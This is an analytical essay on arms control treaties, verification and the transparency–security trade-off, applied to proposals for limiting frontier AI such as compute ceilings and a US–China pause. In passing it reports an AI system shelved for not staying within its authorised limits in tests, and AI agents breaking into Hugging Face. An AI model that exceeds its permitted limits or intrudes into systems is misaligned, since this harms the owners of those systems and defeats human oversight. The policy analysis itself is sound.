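On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

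Embedded evaluators could reduce fear by giving each company better evidence that its rivals were taking precautions, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Coordinating the pace would address temptation more directly, but competitors that agree to delay products may face antitrust problems, and a company outside the arrangement could pull ahead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But VOA reported that by 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence.

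On 29 September Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and no Chinese company signed it. An auditor could expose a broken promise, but customers, investors or the government would have to impose any penalty.

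### Whether voluntary restraint survives competition

Critics of voluntary restraint say that it lasts only until a rival threatens to get ahead, and Anthropic's record supports them. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Yet companies did stop some work that year. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions set the company back, but they also protected it from the consequences of releasing a system it could not control. The pause lasted about an eighth as long as the four-month average lead over open-weight models that Epoch AI measured. A six-month pause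 would be a much harder test of restraint, especially since OpenAI's closest American competitors are probably less than four months behind.

The historical successes also provide little evidence about whether a state would give up a technology it expected to be decisive, because states restrain themselves most readily when they have little to lose. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless, and many American naval officers regarded tactical nuclear weapons as a burden on their ships.

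Defenders reply that voluntary steps create habits and facts that a later treaty can build on. Embedded evaluators, for instance, could develop the tests and train the people that a future inspectorate would need. The Biological Weapons Convention followed Nixon's decision within three years, although the Soviet programme shows that a treaty does not make a promise reliable.

Early restraint can also fail without ruining the chances of a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The three countries still signed a treaty in 1963 banning all tests except those underground. The pause may have helped by giving negotiators time to study how to detect tests, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had also given the countries' leaders a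 new reason to agree.

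## Arms control treaties and what they limit

The 1963 test ban let its three original signatories keep all their warheads, build more and test them underground. It still counts as arms control under the broad definition that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961. Their definition covers "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for (quoted in Egel and Vaynman 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*).

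Disarmament means reducing or eliminating weapons, and non-proliferation means keeping them from new holders. Arms control can include both, but it can also result in more weapons. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in exposed silos, and a treaty lets each replace them with 150 on submarines. The total rises from 200 to 300, but neither side can now expect to disarm the other by striking first.

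### Why rivals sign the same treaty for different reasons

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, connects three purposes of arms control with three theories about why wars start:

- Disarmament appeals to people who blame arms manufacturers, military lobbies and the attitudes they encourage. They want fewer weapons and weaker lobbies.
- Stability appeals to people who blame weapons that reward whoever attacks first. They want to limit those weapons and leave defensive ones alone.
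- Advantage appeals to people who blame aggressive states. They want to hold those states back while peaceful ones stay stronger, as Britain and the United States tried to do when they held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength between the world wars.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 served all three purposes. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors. Supporters of stability wanted it to remove a reason to build more missiles. If a state wants 200 warheads to get through and its rival has 100 perfect interceptors, it needs 300 warheads that can survive an attack, or 1,200 if the rival has 1,000 interceptors.

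Supporters of disarmament could welcome the same treaty as a first step. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), who was a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, argues that Soviet leaders had a more competitive motive, which was to hold back American technology in areas where their own was behind.

A treaty is easier to sign when its supporters have different motives, but those differences can cause trouble later. Supporters of disarmament often accept partial limits because they expect to add more, while supporters of stability tend to want a permanent solution to a particular military problem. A government that signed to gain an advantage has little reason to stay in the treaty once that advantage is gone.

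### Choosing what to limit

A treaty can restrict a weapon at any stage between the laboratory and the battlefield, and each choice leaves something uncontrolled.

| What the treaty limits | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | New START: 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Storing more warheads; building short-range ones |
| Types | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Putting similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
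| Testing | The 1963 test ban | Testing underground |
| Production | A proposed ban on making fissile material for weapons | Using existing stocks |
| Possession | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Keeping dual-use ingredients |
| Use | The 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare | Building and storing the weapons |

Negotiators prefer to limit things that inspectors can count, but those may not matter most. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy only 500 silos and have nothing left. With ten warheads on each missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Both sides would still be obeying the limit, but the danger of a first strike would be much greater.

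SALT I, signed in 1972, capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, considers this omission one of the agreement's most glaring failures. START and New START counted warheads as well as launchers.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

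States without nuclear weapons can still gain from such an unequal treaty. Suppose a state gains 4 from having a bomb and loses 3 for each neighbour that has one. If the state and two neighbours all build bombs, each ends up with 4 − 6 = −2. If none does, each gets 0, even though five distant powers are still armed. But a state that cheated alone would get 4, so the treaty needs inspectors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2025 there were nine. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, as do American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan, which could have built their own weapons.

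Several members have broken the treaty's rules. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes, and the IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had violated its inspection agreement. The treaty survived these cases. As Egel and Vaynman point out, no member left the treaty when the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and North Korea's departure did not start a rush to build bombs.

Enforcement has since become harder. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, says in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that Russia and China once supported pressure on Iran and North Korea but now obstruct it. It adds that the United States also damaged trust by abandoning the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

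### Germs, chemicals and the test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose, which is hard to judge from dual-use equipment alone.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept a secret weapons programme, much of it hidden within Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths of 1979. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Treaty members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United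 States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching violators.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals, compulsory declarations and an inspectorate. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, eliminating the last of the declared stockpiles. This was easier than nuclear disarmament would be, because neither Russia nor the United States still relied on nerve gas to deter an attack.

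The test of purpose also covers chemicals that are not on the convention's lists. The Novichok nerve agents were unlisted at the time of the 2018 attack in Britain, and members added them only in 2019, but using any poison as a weapon was already illegal. Inspectors' routine work, however, relies heavily on listed chemicals and declared sites, so a state that invents a new agent and declares nothing can avoid much of this scrutiny. Syria showed how much a member could hide, though Egel and Vaynman note that its use of chemical weapons did not lead many other members to use them.

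### The United States, Russia and China after New START

Besides limiting deployed warheads, New START allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. It did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

Before New START expired in February 2026, Russia offered to extend the treaty's limits for a year. The Quincy Institute urged the Trump administration to accept, add ways of checking compliance and open three-way talks with Russia and China. An extension would have allowed more time to negotiate, but it would not have covered China, which had refused to join talks on limiting its arsenal.

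China argued that its forces were too small to need a limit while the American and Russian arsenals were so much larger. That argument weakens as China builds more weapons, but agreeing on a number would still be difficult. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would permit a large Chinese expansion, while a ceiling near China's present level would require deep American and Russian cuts.

A treaty among the United States, Russia and China could fail even if all three wanted one. If the United States insisted on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to deter both, and Russia insisted on equality with the United States, both demands could be met only if China had no warheads. At least one country would have to accept numerical inferiority, perhaps in exchange for limits on something else, such as American missile defences.

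### Must arms control with such rivals fail?

Trachtenberg argues that arms control must fail because the United States wants to preserve the present world order while Russia and China want to replace it. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's observation that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain, for instance, but has no reason to want them. Trachtenberg also points to a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating. The Soviet Union's largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the ABM Treaty, which was supposed to make such a build-up unnecessary.

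Rivals have reached agreements in tense periods. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the NPT during the Vietnam War, and Egel and Vaynman note that the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 while earlier Soviet violations remained unresolved. In their view, an agreement does not require trust, as long as each side believes the other also benefits. Two states that disagree about who should dominate Asia can still both prefer not to pay for another 1,000 warheads.

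The 1987 INF Treaty is weaker evidence that arms control works than it looks, because Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy. Russia later violated the treaty. The build-up after the ABM Treaty could show that Soviet leaders never wanted stability, or that negotiators should have capped warheads instead of launchers.

New START is a better test of Trachtenberg's claim that arms control must fail, and it shows that the claim is too strong. The treaty limited both sides' arsenals and gave each side information about the other for more than a decade. Wolfsthal judged in 2020 that Russia was still complying, six years after it had seized Crimea, and the treaty lasted through the first year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine before Russia suspended it. Trachtenberg is right, however, that a treaty cannot settle a political conflict.

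### Autonomous weapons

Negotiators could limit AI at any of the same stages, but so far the most formal talks concern its use in weapons. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

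Many governments favour a two-part treaty on autonomous weapons. One part would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The other would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long they could operate.

Under its 2023 mandate, the expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to write the elements of a possible agreement. Those elements would not bind anyone until governments had turned them into a treaty and ratified it. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among those against, but that majority could not force the expert group to reach an agreement.

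Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and they would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons. Compliance would also be hard to judge, because a software update could let a drone act without waiting for human approval. And a treaty on weapons would leave companies free to train more powerful AI for civilian customers.

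### Why proposals for AI limit compute

People who worry about superintelligence want to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. The amount of calculation used in training is easier to plan and count. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text the model processes. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion pieces of text would therefore need about 10^24 FLOP.

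Governments can also control the specialised chips that large training runs need. Alexander (2026) notes in *Introducing Plan A* that the few companies able to design or make these chips are all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model.

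Compute has some of the advantages that fissile material has in nuclear agreements. The comparison is imperfect because better algorithms can make the same amount of compute more powerful, while a given quantity of plutonium has no similar way to improve.

### The ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues

The idea of a treaty on compute is not new. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted one that borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A more detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Their main rules are:

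- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires approval, monitoring and methods that inspectors already know.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

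The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

The ceiling is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems.

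Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They also warn that stopping new training is enough only if no existing system can already cause a catastrophe, and this concern has grown since they wrote. In July 2026, agents running on models that OpenAI had already trained broke into Hugging Face. A ceiling on new training would not have stopped them, so a treaty signed now might also have to restrict how people run existing models.

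### What Plan A would forbid

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

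Both governments would first declare their compute and pause all new training. They would then trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move almost all of them to sites the other side could audit. Companies could resume training under a ceiling on capability, which the governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts while AI systems at that level worked on making more advanced AI safe.

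Plan A would forbid companies to let automated AI research run out of control and require them to publish how they train their models. It would let AI advance gradually as companies trained models with more compute, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable.

Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, thinks China might accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is less willing to pause, but a pause in that model preserves the leader's advantage, whereas Plan A lets followers catch up. This also makes Plan A less appealing to Americans who see arms control as a way to keep an advantage.

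Plan A is also vague about how the two governments would make decisions. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make compute visible but provides no procedure for deciding what to do next. If American officials considered a new model safe and Chinese officials did not, audits would show both sides what the model was but would not settle whether to raise the ceiling. The council proposed by Scher and colleagues could deadlock in the same way.

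Finke examines when an agreement should relax its limits and finds a similar conflict. A simple test, such as a fixed date, is easy to check but may have little to do with safety. Experts could assess safety better, but governments might dispute their judgement. He recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

### When better algorithms erode the ceiling

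Researchers sometimes combine hardware and software in a single measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Under a treaty that limits only computation, effective compute can keep rising as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

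At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need 10^24 after a little over four years, and anyone with approval could train it legally. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to divide every threshold by three each year. After three years, the limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would be less than one chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress.

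This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. If their rules slowed the improvement to 20 per cent a year, the same hundredfold gain would take 25 years. They think inspectors could monitor the work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and some of them would report violations. However, the Soviet biological weapons programme had a large workforce that kept its full scale secret for well over a decade.

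Plan A would slow progress in algorithms too, but it would let companies train more capable models as hardware grows. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that total compute in the scenario rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with up to 10,000 times as much hardware. Plan A would respond by destroying the data centres built after the deal, so both governments would need to be able to carry out that threat.

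Critics replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that it should go further and stop researchers from sharing new methods. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if two governments both had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. Another suggestion was to restrict hardware tightly and let algorithms improve, which its proponent thought could gain 15 to 30 years.

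How long any of these limits would last depends on whether small projects can find major improvements without large amounts of compute. One commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If so, a ceiling on compute would also slow research, and the threefold annual improvement would not continue under a treaty. But the remaining 10 per cent could matter a lot if it included another advance like the transformer.

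## The trade-off between transparency and security

A limit on warheads or compute protects nobody if a rival can secretly exceed it. Fear of such cheating is the usual explanation for why states seldom agree to limit their arms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

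Agreed limits on arms could save large sums. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. The count is a rough measure, since a treaty may bind 190 states or cover only a single border zone, but most arming has taken place without any agreed limit.

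Coe and Vaynman explain the puzzle by arguing that inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone looking for banned missiles on a military base also learns where the guards stand and which aircraft can fly. The transparency–security trade-off is the conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that a rival gains a military advantage.

### Two states and two kinds of deal

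In the model, a monitoring state A and an arming state B divide something worth 1 in every period. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or a matching build-up. If B accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on arming.

B also chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring. In a closed deal, A relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. In an open deal, B helps, for example by admitting inspectors or reporting what it has.

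The table simplifies the notation and gives invented values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of receiving 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Value today of everything the states can divide | 10 |
| λ | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | B's cost of arming for one period | 0.1 |
| W | B's value once it has armed | 8 |
| V_A, V_B | Each state's value without a deal | 6.5 and 2.5 |
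| S | Surplus from a deal: 1/(1 − δ) − V_A − V_B | 1 |
| τ | A's chance, per period, of detecting arming that has not yet succeeded | Varies |
| C_A, C_B | Each state's value from a conflict that starts while B is open | Varies |

Without a deal, B would arm and A would respond with a war or an arms race. On these figures, the conflict destroys 1 of the 10 units available, so both states could gain by avoiding it.

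### The transparency requirement

A closed deal is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V_B) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. Arming costs k now and has a chance λ of raising B's value from V_B to W in the next period. The left-hand side is what B risks. A can offer at most the surplus S for good behaviour. B loses this reward if it arms successfully, because everyone then knows, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

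In the example, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.5 − 0.1 = 0.395, and the expected loss is 0.09 + 0.81τ, where τ is A's probability of detecting a violation in each period. The expected loss outweighs the temptation only if τ is at least 0.38. If A's satellites and spies provide only 0.2, a closed deal fails.

The amount of monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much a violation would matter. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden 101st weapon would change the balance of power much less than a hidden first one.

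### The security requirement

B can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by arming. With perfect monitoring, A would discover any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends this result to two states that can both arm.

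The result assumes that a state can arm only a little in a single period. If one state could break out and gain a decisive advantage before the other reacted, a state that had stopped its own programme might be worse off than if it had never signed the agreement.

Once inspections also expose B's weaknesses, an open deal must meet a second condition:

1 + δC_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

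The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided. The term δC_A is what A could get by attacking in the next period, while B is still open. The remaining terms are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal has to give each state at least as much as its alternative, so the two alternatives together cannot exceed the total available.

In the example, expelling the inspectors and arming is worth about 2.94 to B, measured from the next period, which leaves at most 7.06 for A. If openness raises A's value from conflict above 7.06, no division can satisfy both states, and B is right to fear that A will exploit what it has learned. This is a commitment problem because A cannot credibly promise to ignore useful military information.

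The first condition still applies to an open deal. If A would rather attack an open B than return to having no deal, C_A and C_B replace V_A and V_B, including in the formula for S.

Suppose A can detect 20 per cent of violations by itself, and each extra 10 percentage points of detection moves 0.1 of the value of conflict from B to A. Any detection rate between about 40 and 76 per cent would then satisfy both states. If each 10 points moved 0.4 instead, A would need a detection rate of about 52 per cent but B could safely allow only 34 per cent, so no inspection system would work even though both states wanted a deal.

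The trade-off is milder when inspectors need to visit only a few large sites that contain little else of military interest. Plants that make fissile material fit this description fairly well. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller operation that a state could hide at many military bases, so checking a ban on that step would require access that poses a much greater risk to the state's security.

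### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme remained secret until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Inspectors could have provided better evidence only with access to the places that kept Saddam safe. The security organisation that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was encouraging attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime.

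By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes and had no hidden weapons. It still obstructed inspectors to protect its security, and many American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

The evidence does not establish Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Saddam planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave him another reason to resist permanent inspection. Iraq also readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them enter presidential palaces, yet the United States invaded four months later. The trade-off explains Iraq's conduct in the 1990s better than it explains the American decision to go to war.

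### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but failed to agree on land or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each country could see without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty considered inspections unnecessary for counting ships, and a French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. Spies could miss small violations of the tonnage limits, but they could not miss a battleship being built in secret.

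Armies and air forces could expand much faster. Conscription gave a country trained reserves, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Monitoring was possible. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. But neither Britain nor the United States wanted similar inspectors at home.

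Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, but was hiding that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", which could have destroyed French confidence in the promise. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn how poorly they had defended the Philippines.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the Iraq case because the same governments faced the same rivals at the same time and reached different results for different weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the negotiation records for an alternative explanation, that governments simply wanted to limit offensive weapons. Governments argued about which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

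### The nuclear freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. It asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials also doubted that they could safely accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed. But without inspections they could not check Soviet compliance.

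Eight years later, the two countries signed SALT I, which required no inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, better satellites made this possible. The negotiators also shifted the limits from missiles to launchers, because satellites could count silos but not missiles. The need for easy monitoring helps explain why SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

Vaynman and Volpe give a different explanation in *Dual Use Deception*, arguing that Soviet nuclear missiles had become easier to recognise, whatever the quality of the satellites. American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets still took off from well-known pads.

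Both changes probably helped, and so did the growth of the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent, but by 1972 it had caught up. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the success was due to monitoring.

### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would study its other weapons.

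American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own inspection proposal. It would have let Soviet inspectors into places as irrelevant as a breakfast cereal factory, so the officials nicknamed it "Fruit Loops". More worryingly, the inspectors could also have studied American radar and stealth technology.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a treaty with short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side. Sensors there could detect a banned missile without revealing details of a permitted one. The United States considered the risk of some hidden Soviet violations tolerable.

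Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they would let inspectors learn. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspections of conventional forces would reveal how disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that secrecy was protecting incompetent officials more than the country.

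These talks fit the model closely because the two sides negotiated inspections down to a level that both considered safe. But Gorbachev may have been willing to accept inspections because he wanted an agreement, even if his willingness also helped him get one.

### What the 40 per cent figure measures

Using a dataset of national military capabilities, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. The Cold War was by far the most expensive arms race in history.

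It does not show that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of military spending. States would have kept some forces under any agreement, and other obstacles to agreement might have remained. If better inspections would have saved a quarter of the money spent in these races, the trade-off would account for 10 per cent of world military spending. Nobody knows the real fraction. Coe and Vaynman also did not choose the cases at random, so they cannot use them to show how often the trade-off prevents agreements elsewhere.

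### Domestic politics and the pursuit of superiority

Arms control also has domestic opponents, but Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections carried no security risk, a government could satisfy the hawks by demanding as many as they wanted.

This works for opponents whose real concern is cheating, but others may object to the limits themselves. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe at home, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and be blamed for it. Public disputes over inspections are therefore weak evidence for the theory, and internal documents are better. For example, a secret 1951 CIA study concluded that more thorough inspections would expose more of both Soviet and American secrets.

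Akhromeyev's objections also show that domestic politics can affect what a government counts as a security risk. Generals often advise on whether to allow an inspection, and they may object to one that would embarrass them even if it would not harm the country.

In her later work, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can help arms control. If a state is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, it sees no point in negotiating. If a change of leaders or a political crisis makes it only 50 per cent sure, an agreement with strict monitoring may be worth the risk. She notes that in 1986 Soviet advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. Political upheaval helps explain when states reach an agreement, while the trade-off between transparency and security affects what monitoring they can accept.

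Other scholars think states avoid arms control because they want superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to achieve it cheaply, for instance through equal percentage cuts that preserve its lead.

That reply requires both states to agree on how a race would end. In the model, they know each other's prospects. Suppose instead that A expects to get 6.5 from conflict and B expects to get 4. Satisfying both would take 10.5, but only 10 is available. Perfect inspections of B's arming would not settle the disagreement. China's refusal to discuss limits on its arsenal also appears to be a dispute about terms.

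### Two tests for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe use the trade-off to explain why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. They apply two tests.

- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military and civilian uses apart. It depends on whether the two look different, develop along different paths and operate in different places, and on how quickly a civilian version could become a military one.
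- Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is more likely to expose unrelated military or commercial secrets.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prospects for agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best, with several ways to monitor | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Moderate, with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
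| Easy to tell apart | High | Moderate, with intelligence or restricted inspections | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Worst | Cyber weapons |

A technology can move between categories. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually identify their purpose, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. During three rounds of failed talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such questions, but they would have exposed satellites that American forces relied on.

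Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They found strong support for their theory in 23 cases, moderate support in one and neutral results in five. This is broader evidence than a few selected treaties could provide. However, classifying the cases required judgement, and the researchers already knew which negotiations had succeeded. Only five cases fell into the worst category, including motor vehicles, which states had obvious economic reasons not to restrict.

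### Applying the tests to AI

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category and predicted that attempts to control its military uses would face insurmountable problems. To tell whether a drone waits for human approval, inspectors might have to examine its software, and they could then learn how to defeat the drone. AI is also spreading through the armed forces and the economy, so the same code could reveal weaknesses in many other systems.

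Their alternative is to regulate what states do with AI, such as which targets they attack, because others can observe the effects. But others can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a single unlawful drone strike, but not for the release of a system that nobody can stop.

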